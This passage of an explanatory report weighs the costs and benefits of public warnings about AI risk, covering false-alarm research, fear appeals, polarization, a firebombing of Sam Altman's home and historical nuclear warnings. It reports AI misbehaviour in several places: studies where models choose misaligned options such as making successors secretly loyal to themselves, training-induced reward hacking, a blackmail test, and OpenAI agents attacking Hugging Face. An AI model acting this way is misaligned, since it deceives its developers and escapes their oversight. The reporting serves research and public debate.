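He also works out how much credibility such a warning should lose, using Western weapons deliveries to Ukraine as his example. On one theory, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon, while on the other it has no chance. Someone who first thinks the two theories equally likely and then sees three deliveries pass without a nuclear attack should still give the first theory a probability of 48.5%.

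That protects people who warn of small risks, but not people who sound certain. If the first theory had put the chance at 50% each time, the same three uneventful deliveries would have cut its probability to about 11%. MIRI is much closer to sounding certain than to warning of a small risk, because it tells the public that building misaligned AI smarter than humans will kill everyone. But it doesn't say that today's systems will do so. In a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away, so it is too early to call that forecast a false alarm.

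One reader of MIRI's update thought it could also lose credibility if researchers seemed to make progress on controlling AI, whether or not the progress was real. People who had insisted that the problem was too hard might then be ignored when they warned about anything else. Another commenter accepted that risk, arguing that MIRI should say what it believes and that people should trust it less if it proves wrong. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a member of MIRI's communications team writes that respectability may be overrated but credibility isn't, and gives caution about credibility as a reason the group had published so little in the previous six months.

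### Why some groups turned to the public

For years, the AI safety community mostly avoided the public because its members feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence, according to Transformer. The fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of superintelligence helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that donors instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

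Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the group began working on making such systems safe. By the end of 2020, its leaders had concluded that their latest research program had largely failed. They now think technical work is very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slow AI development.

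MIRI lists three developments in 2023 that led it to prioritize policy and communication. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some MIRI staff had expected. The public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected, and an article by Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Finally, leading scientists and company heads began to speak openly about extinction, as in the one-sentence CAIS statement. At a Senate forum that year, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking participants for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

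This is thin evidence that the wider public was ready to listen. People who click on an article about the end of the world are not a random sample, and Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no rise in searches for "AI extinction". MIRI's main audience is still policymakers and their staff, and it wants public support in order to influence them. It chose a blunt tone because many other groups were already offering a softened version of the message, and because it thought only the full version could justify measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown.

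Others moved because they thought few people had heard the message. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such research was now plentiful and that the field needed people to explain it. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, spoke of a "massive awareness gap". Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching institutions directly, made a similar point in February in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He wrote that policy groups worry about persuading people when most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI. By September, most Americans were telling Quinnipiac pollsters that the risk concerned them, although people can say this without having thought about the risk before.

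In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht gives a less flattering explanation. He says safety advocates wanted a new approach because they had won few recent policy victories, faced political opposition and saw no obvious way to succeed. Both explanations can be true. A group that is failing to persuade officials has good reason to try the public, but its frustration isn't evidence that the public will respond.

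### The rule forecasters use

Weather forecasters face the same choice between warning too often and too rarely, and they treat it as a calculation. In the simplest version, a forecaster should warn if the expected loss without a warning is greater than the cost of responding to one. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. When the boy cries wolf, six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, for a total cost of $60. A wolf would eat about three sheep worth $200 each, for a loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. If he follows this rule perfectly, as many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false.

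A public campaign costs money whether or not anyone listens, so its version of the rule needs one more number. Let p be the probability of harm, r the share of people who heed the warning, L the loss averted if everyone heeds it, and C the fixed cost of warning. Without a warning, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the cost is C plus the losses of those who ignore it, which come to (1 − r) × p × L. Warning is the cheaper choice when

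p × r × L > C.

Suppose a warning campaign costs $2 million (C) and would prevent a $50 million loss (L) if the harm occurred and everyone had heeded the warning. With everyone heeding it, the campaign is worth its cost when the probability of harm is above 2/50, or 4%. If only half do, it prevents half as much loss, and the threshold doubles to 8%. So if one false alarm halves the number of people who listen, the next danger has to be twice as likely before a warning about it is worth the money.

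In the fable, a warning takes effort only from the villagers who run up the hill. If half the villagers stay in bed, the total effort and the total benefit both halve, so the threshold stays at 10%. But if people listen less because they have heard too many false alarms, the forecaster faces a trade-off, because lowering the threshold catches more disasters but loses listeners. Roulston and Smith tried a simple case in which the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so 30% of people heed a forecaster who warns only above 30%. They also assumed that forecasts of every probability are equally common and that responding takes very little effort. The best threshold is then about 58%, far above what the simple rule suggests. At the time, the UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

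The apparent case for holding back is weaker when the event is rare. In a second model, Roulston and Smith made high-probability forecasts uncommon and users very intolerant of false alarms. Choosing the best threshold then reduced the average cost by less than 5%, because such users had hardly any near-certain forecasts to act on. Waiting until a danger is almost certain doesn't help much if forecasts rarely reach that level before the disaster.

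One proposed solution is for forecasters to state the probability and let people decide for themselves. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier studies in which people made better decisions with probabilities than with a single best guess, though not the best possible ones. A stated probability also makes it easier to judge a warning fairly afterward, provided the audience remembers it. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers hear "5%", find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist anyway.

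### What false alarms do to later warnings

Many people assume that false alarms make the public complacent. *Crying Wolf*, from the Australian research center Bushfire CRC, describes this "warning fatigue" as conventional wisdom and notes that in 2010 the US National Weather Service was trying to issue fewer false alarms for that reason. Tornado warnings are a good test of the assumption because most of them are false alarms. Barnes puts the 2008 rate at 75%, and it had hardly changed in twenty years.

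The studies disagree. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties in places with different records of false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured significantly more people where there had recently been more false alarms, Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). He sees merit in issuing fewer false alarms even if forecasters then miss some storms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington ran an experiment on people's willingness to take precautions. *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2015) also presents their experiment as evidence that false alarms do harm.

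In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that a county's actual rate of false tornado alarms did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took shelter or other protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm rate did not correlate with the actual rate in their county. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more care.

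The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which matter most, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Lim and colleagues looked at what individuals said and did, but people may overstate how careful they are. Neither result justifies assuming that one mistaken warning would be a disaster for everyone who warns later.

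Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, concludes that a single false alarm usually doesn't reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened. Explanations can also make people more willing to tolerate repeated false alarms, although warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting early action over time. This gives people who warn about AI a practical reason to say in advance what would count as being wrong, and to explain any mistake openly.

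### Where the rule fails for AI

A weather forecaster can check her estimates of p by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can check estimates of the probability of human extinction this way, and thoughtful people disagree widely about them. The size of L makes the problem worse. If the loss in the earlier example were 5 million instead of 50, a perfectly heeded warning would be worth issuing at odds of one in 2.5 million. Almost any story about the end of the world would pass that test, however weak the evidence, so the rule can't be used to separate good warnings from bad ones. A realistic C would also have to include harms that are harder to measure, such as lost credibility, hype, polarization and fear.

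Tornadoes come back every spring, so a forecaster's mistakes average out and the public can learn how much to trust her. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never. If it never happens, people may not be able to tell whether the warning was wrong or whether it worked, just as they still argue about warnings of the Y2K computer bug. But smaller AI failures repeat, and a campaigner who predicts those can build the kind of track record that worldspiritsockpuppet recommends.

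The third problem is r. Anyone who heeds a tornado warning can go to the basement and be safer, whatever the neighbors do. A person who heeds a warning about superintelligence is no safer until governments or companies act, and if half the public heeds it, the result might be all of the benefit or none. For such a warning, r is the chance that the campaign changes policy. If that chance is 10%, the threshold in the first example rises from 4% to 40%. The policy also has to be good. Leicht points out that demands that rally a crowd, such as a halt to new data centers, don't necessarily make good policy.

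The rule works much better for a notice saying that a chatbot makes mistakes. A company can measure how often its chatbot is wrong, the mistakes happen every day, and a user who checks an answer benefits without waiting for a new law. Displaying the notice also costs almost nothing. Its main drawbacks are that people spend time checking answers that were right and ignore some good advice, so the company would also need to measure these effects before deciding that the notice was worthwhile.

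## Harms a warning can cause

Even an accurate warning about AI can do unintended damage. Critics name seven side effects, listed here from the strongest evidence that warnings cause them to the weakest: general distrust, paralyzing fear, effects on the training of later AI systems, hype, polarization, violence and distraction from present harms. The order doesn't reflect how serious each harm would be. Violence is near the bottom because the evidence consists of only one case.

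### Distrust of things that are true

People who hear that AI can produce convincing falsehoods may begin to doubt true things as well. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested a related concern in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation or news coverage of it. All three reduced belief in false information, but they also made accurate information seem less credible.

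In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow describe two online experiments in which they warned people about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made videos of public figures saying things they never said. The warnings didn't help people spot fakes, but made them more likely to think a video was fake, even when nobody had altered it.

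In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described a "liar's dividend." Someone caught on a real recording, such as a dishonest politician, can dismiss it as a fake, and the excuse becomes more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes. If they are right, public warnings about deepfakes also help liars, and more effective warnings help them more.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw written or video reports of real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation won the politician more support than apologizing or staying silent. The false claim worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not reduce people's general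 trust in the media. The researchers ran the experiments before realistic AI video was common, so the claim may work better against video now. They did not test whether public warnings make such claims more believable.

Some loss of trust is healthy if people were too trusting before. The important test is whether they get better at telling true from false, and a general warning can fail this test while appearing to work. Suppose a warning makes people 20 percentage points less likely to believe any video, real or fake. If 5 out of every 100 videos they see are fake, they will reject one more fake and 19 more real ones.

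Distrust ranks first because separate randomized experiments found that warnings caused it. But none of these experiments tested warnings about AI systems that deceive people on their own initiative, and a claim such as "AI agents attacked a company" gives people no obvious reason to doubt a video. The risk is greatest for warnings about scams and fake media, which should tell people how to check a recording or a caller. A similar problem arises when a notice makes users distrust everything a chatbot tells them.

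### Fear with nothing to do about it

Many campaigners worry that frightening people about AI will make them give up. The best-known account of when this happens is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the danger seems minor or remote, they ignore the warning. If it frightens them, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes to both try to control the danger by acting. Others try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting whoever brought it up.

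A smoker who hears about lung cancer can call a helpline, and quitting will lower the risk. Someone who hears that superintelligence could kill everyone may not know what to do, and may doubt that anything they do would matter. Under the model, this kind of AI warning is therefore the most likely to make people turn away.

Researchers have tested the model many times, mostly with health messages. Witte and Mike Allen combined the earlier results in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000). Strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones, and they changed behavior most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective. People reacted most defensively when a message made them very afraid but gave them little sense that they could do anything effective.

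Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), which covered 248 samples and 27,372 people. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior combined was d = 0.29. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Messages worked better when they described an effective action and when people had to act only once.

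Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok are more skeptical. Their review, *Threatening communication* (2013), included only experiments that independently varied the threat and people's belief that they could do something about it, and then measured what people did. Only six qualified, and in those a stronger threat changed behavior only when people also held that belief.

The two reviews conflict less than they appear to. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted changes in attitudes and intentions, which are easier to produce than changes in behavior, and a warning can work on average even if a minority of people turn away from it. Neither review suggests that fear usually paralyzes people. But a warning that doesn't suggest any action may persuade many people that AI is dangerous, and so could look successful in an opinion poll, without changing what they do.

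Some AI campaigners seem to understand this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one video made with ControlAI was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title pairs a threat of death with an easy action. Writing to a legislator is also a one-time act, which should help. However, the reviews mostly cover health advice that helps a patient even if no one else follows it, so they can't show whether people will believe that a letter works.

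### Warnings that become training data

Language models learn from text on the internet, including warnings about AI. A model trained on thousands of accounts of AI systems lying to their makers might learn that this is how an AI behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means pursuing goals that a system's developers did not intend.

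Researchers tested the idea by comparing four versions of a small language model. One learned from ordinary web text. Two others learned from the same text with about 1% invented documents added, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. In these documents, AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved badly for one version and well for the other. For the fourth, they removed most of the text about AI.

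Each model then answered 4,174 questions with two options, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The researchers left the other situations out of the documents to see whether the models had learned a general tendency.

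| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Stories of bad behavior raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points in the situations they covered and had no effect in the others. The increase took the model from slightly below the 50% expected by chance to about 50%. Companies also train a model further before releasing it. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on the stories made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because unwanted behavior is easier to correct once a model has learned to represent it. But when the researchers added such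 stories only late in the initial training, some of the harm remained after the further training.

Removing AI content had a larger effect, but this is weak evidence for keeping quiet. The filter flagged about 9% of the original training text, including novels about evil machines and neutral discussion of AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from removing warnings. Each version was also trained only once, and these models are far less capable than commercial ones.

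Reward hacking means finding a way to score well without doing the task properly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training Anthropic's Claude on documents that merely discussed its tendency to reward hack could make it do so more or less often, depending on the documents. They call the work preliminary and compare it to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

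Anthropic's researchers think the model in their blackmail test most likely learned the behavior from science fiction, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). If so, campaigners are a small part of the problem, because stories about murderous computers appeared decades before advertisements about AI risk. Anthropic also reports that training on documents about Claude's principles, and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably, improved Claude's behavior in tests that looked nothing like the stories.

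*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against publicly discussing AI threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, but otherwise supports openness. That may be sensible for a researcher who has invented a new way for AI to escape monitoring, but it gives little reason to soften public warnings, which rarely contain such details. The public also can't act on a warning it never hears, while developers can filter a harmful document out of their models' training data or add better ones.

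### Hype and the race to build AI

Warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to end civilization can also serve the interests of the companies building it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects several versions of this objection. Talk of existential risk makes a company's product sound impressive and attracts investment, which fuels a global race. It also lets executives dominate discussions of regulation with a message the paper paraphrases as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". Companies can then appear to welcome rules for a future superintelligence while avoiding rules for the products they sell now. The paper adds that academics and charities may advance these interests without meaning to.

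Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, critics of the AI industry, made the related argument in Scientific American that much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or industry-funded academics, and that much of it is unreproducible and full of hype. One of their examples is a Microsoft Research paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. Campaigners who repeat such claims as warnings also spread the company's advertising.

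The best evidence of harm is Nick Bostrom's warning about superintelligence, which helped motivate the founding of OpenAI and so contributed to the race he feared. But his book reached people with money and technical skill when few of them were thinking about the subject. By 2026, governments and investors had already heard many claims about the power of AI, so another advertisement aimed at voters was unlikely to prompt anyone to start a new laboratory.

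It is harder to say whether companies profit from warnings. Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with President Trump back political committees that attack AI safety advocates, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The industry would have little reason to fight these advocates if fear of AI were reliably good publicity. But the committees say the regulation the advocates want would favor Anthropic, whose founders promised to be more careful than their rivals. A warning might therefore help one company and hurt another.

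At a New York Times event in November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that companies are criticized either way. If they talk too much about precautions, critics accuse them of trying to capture regulators or slow innovation, and if they talk only about going faster, people beg them not to kill everyone (Infobae, *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado*, 2026). His complaint has some merit, because critics can read either message as self-serving. But there is still reason to look more closely at a warning from someone who sells the product.

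The warner's motive also doesn't determine whether the warning is true. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help the laboratories. But he sees "a real risk" that many are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. This suggests checking what the warner asks for, because a company gains more from a request to trust its experts than from a demand for outside inspection or a halt.

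Vague predictions of enormous power are the easiest warnings to reuse in a sales pitch, while specific failures are much less flattering. For example, an accurate description of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is unlikely to advertise OpenAI. After the attack, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had tested a dangerous product without proper supervision and then hidden information from the public. OpenAI disputes this account. Infobae reports that the company also moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work.

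### "Doomers" and party politics

Warnings could also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. When an issue is unfamiliar, voters often adopt the views of politicians they already support. If one party endorses a warning and the other mocks it, people may side with their party instead of judging the evidence, and a law that needs votes from both parties becomes harder to pass.

The label "doomer" makes this more likely because it describes a type of person rather than addressing an argument. The industry-backed committees use it for AI safety advocates, whom they accuse of holding back American progress. These committees are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has started his own super PAC. He blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's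 negative view of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Opinion seems to have begun to divide by party. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, so the seven-point gap in its 2026 survey is new. YouGov's gap is much wider, perhaps because it asked how serious the risks are, and the parties may disagree more about that than about whether to be uneasy.

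The direction of the gap can change. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, a US study from 2021, found that conservatives were warier than liberals of AI that does important work, such as diagnosing disease or driving. Its first experiment had only 400 participants, recruited online, and predated ChatGPT. Still, the study suggests that the present gap owes more to recent politics than to a permanent difference between liberals and conservatives.

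Some recent efforts to control AI, however, have drawn support from across the political spectrum. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. All four, along with labor unions and a conservative think tank, had endorsed a declaration that called for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The newspaper notes that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Support for independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's polling was also too broad to come from one party.

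Nobody has shown that warnings caused the partisan gap. Trump's attacks on warnings, the industry's spending and people's feelings about his administration also changed over the same period. Merve Hickok, president of the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, blames the money flowing into both camps for polarizing the field. She says policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to resist. An experiment that gave people the same warning from a Republican, a Democrat or a scientist could help separate these causes. Meanwhile, it seems wise to recruit messengers from both parties before the issue becomes associated with one of them.

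### The attack on Sam Altman's home

If someone sincerely believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone, violence against those executives may seem like self-defense. At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and set fire to a gate. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that nobody was injured.

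Authorities allege that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. They say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there and found kerosene, a lighter and a document opposing AI. In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges.

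The document is the clearest evidence of a link between the attack and warnings about AI. According to the federal complaint, it discusses "our impending extinction" and threatens Altman. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes the writer as saying he must "lead by example" if he is going to urge others to kill. An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious".

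His lawyer, Diamond Ward, gives a different explanation. She told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and that a mental health crisis led to his actions. By July the defense was calling his condition acute psychosis. Both explanations could be true, since a person in a mental health crisis may act on ideas he found elsewhere. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

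It is also unclear which ideas reached him, and from whom. According to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, he had been active two years earlier on a forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction. Neither fact shows why he turned to violence. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were still trying to find out whether he had had help, and wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout.

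Industry insiders, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the attack on Sam Altman's house on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" long before the case reached trial. Altman himself suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker might have played a part, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and he asked people to de-escalate their rhetoric. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI condemned the violence.

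Two days after the attack, someone fired a shot from a car near Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm. The Advocate describes the shooting as a separate incident, and nothing in its account connects it to AI, so it should not be listed among attacks on AI executives.

A single case with a disputed motive can't show how much warnings raise the risk of violence. Tens of millions of Americans say they are concerned about human survival, and almost none of them attack anyone. But even a tiny increase in risk matters when someone could be killed, and campaigners can reduce that risk without hiding what they believe. They can direct anger at policies instead of named individuals, suggest peaceful ways to act, and reject violence before an attack as well as after one.

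### Distraction from present harms

The most common objection to warnings about extinction is that they draw attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists others who have made this argument, including the philosopher David Thorstad. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru goes further and sees talk of extinction as a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

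In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives draw readers' attention away from immediate harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

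Each participant in the main groups saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either the catastrophic risks, the present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be, although not every experiment included all three questions.

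The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, compared with the control group. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes people warier of it. This increase was smaller in the third experiment and no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they tested.

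The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction. People who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected P value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The correction reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss, so the result was worth checking again. In the larger third experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated present harms 0.11 points higher, a difference well within what chance could produce. A large distraction effect on individual readers is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

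People also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents this as the main finding, but its headline is slightly overstated because participants expected both kinds of risk to have about the same impact if they occurred.

Participants in the experiments read a single set of headlines and answered straight afterwards, so the results don't show whether any effect lasted or what years of coverage would do. The participants had also joined a survey website, where they are expected to pay attention. Most importantly, a rating scale lets people give every danger a high score, whereas real attention is more limited. A newspaper that leads with extinction has less space for a story about a biased hiring tool, so its readers may never learn about the tool.

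Legislators, foundations and regulators face the same limit, because they have to divide a fixed amount of time or money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments weaken the case that individuals are distracted, but notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hickok similarly complains that polarization over AI safety is undermining policy at a time when civil rights need more attention.

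The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once believed that warnings about future AI harms distract from present ones, but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He also doubts that the argument holds for policy, because advocates for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they seldom cooperate. His view is an informed judgment, and a proper test would compare how regulators and foundations divided their budgets between present and future harms before and after the warnings of 2023.

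## Earlier warnings of catastrophe: nuclear weapons, gene splicing, climate and Y2K

The warnings about AI that began in 2023 are too recent for anyone to know what they will achieve. Warnings about nuclear weapons, gene splicing, climate change and the Y2K bug have had decades to succeed or fail, and researchers measured how the public responded to some of them. These four cases can't show how often warnings work, because many other warnings have been forgotten.

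### The atomic scientists

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb gave their first warning in secret. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck urged the US government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The committee warned that a surprise attack would make a nuclear arms race harder to prevent. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

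After the war the scientists could speak openly. They founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, gave lectures, lobbied Congress and in 1946 published a popular book of essays, *One World or None*. They wanted civilians to control atomic energy in the United States and an international body to control it worldwide.

The atomic scientists got civilian control of atomic energy but not international control. Congress dropped a bill that many of them thought gave the military too much power, and in August 1946 President Truman signed a law creating a civilian commission. Historians generally credit the scientists with helping to defeat the earlier bill. But the new law also imposed strict secrecy, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms for international control. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

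The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the atomic scientists' use of fear may have worked against them. A frightened public could want the world to give up nuclear weapons, but it could just as easily want America to have more of them than its rival.

### *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear war that destroys Kansas City and devastates the nearby town of Lawrence. The film ended with text expressing hope that nations would find a way to avoid such a war, but it didn't recommend any policy. The Arms Control Association's article "The Day After" puts the audience at about 100 million, then a record for a television film.

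The film drew on a fear that already existed. Hundreds of thousands of people rallied against the arms race in New York in June 1982. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that, in surveys, the feeling that nuclear war was imminent peaked that year and was already declining when the film appeared.

Two research teams surveyed people before and after the broadcast. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned the same households two weeks before it and again afterward. Nuclear war was more on people's minds after the broadcast, and they said they were more likely to take part in antinuclear activities. This change was strongest among those who had watched the film. But people also thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent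 one.

Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity and controversy around the film affected them too. Real events may also explain the changes, since the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. The survey had no group that escaped both the publicity and the news, so it can't fully separate their effects.

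Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, avoided most of this problem by telephoning random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening it aired. They found that it had not transformed people's views on nuclear war or arms spending. To see whether people had acted, they also looked at communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. Support for President Reagan unexpectedly rose, as often happens to leaders in a crisis. ABC's live discussion after the film may have contributed, because Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, took part.

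The two results are compatible, because people can become more worried about nuclear war and say they intend to act, yet do nothing and not change their minds about missiles. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schofield and Pavelchak's study as evidence that the film mobilized the public, but the study measured only intentions. Crossen and colleagues looked for actual mobilization and did not find it.

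The film may have affected Reagan more than the other 100 million viewers. He watched it at Camp David a month before the broadcast, over his chief of staff's objections, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. In January 1984 Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles.

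The diary shows that the film moved him, but not that it changed his policy. In the same entry he concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, which he already believed. He had said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Other events that autumn gave him reason to worry, such as the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise that alarmed some officials in Moscow. The 1987 treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Craig describes the film as one cause among several, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

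### The scientists who paused their own research

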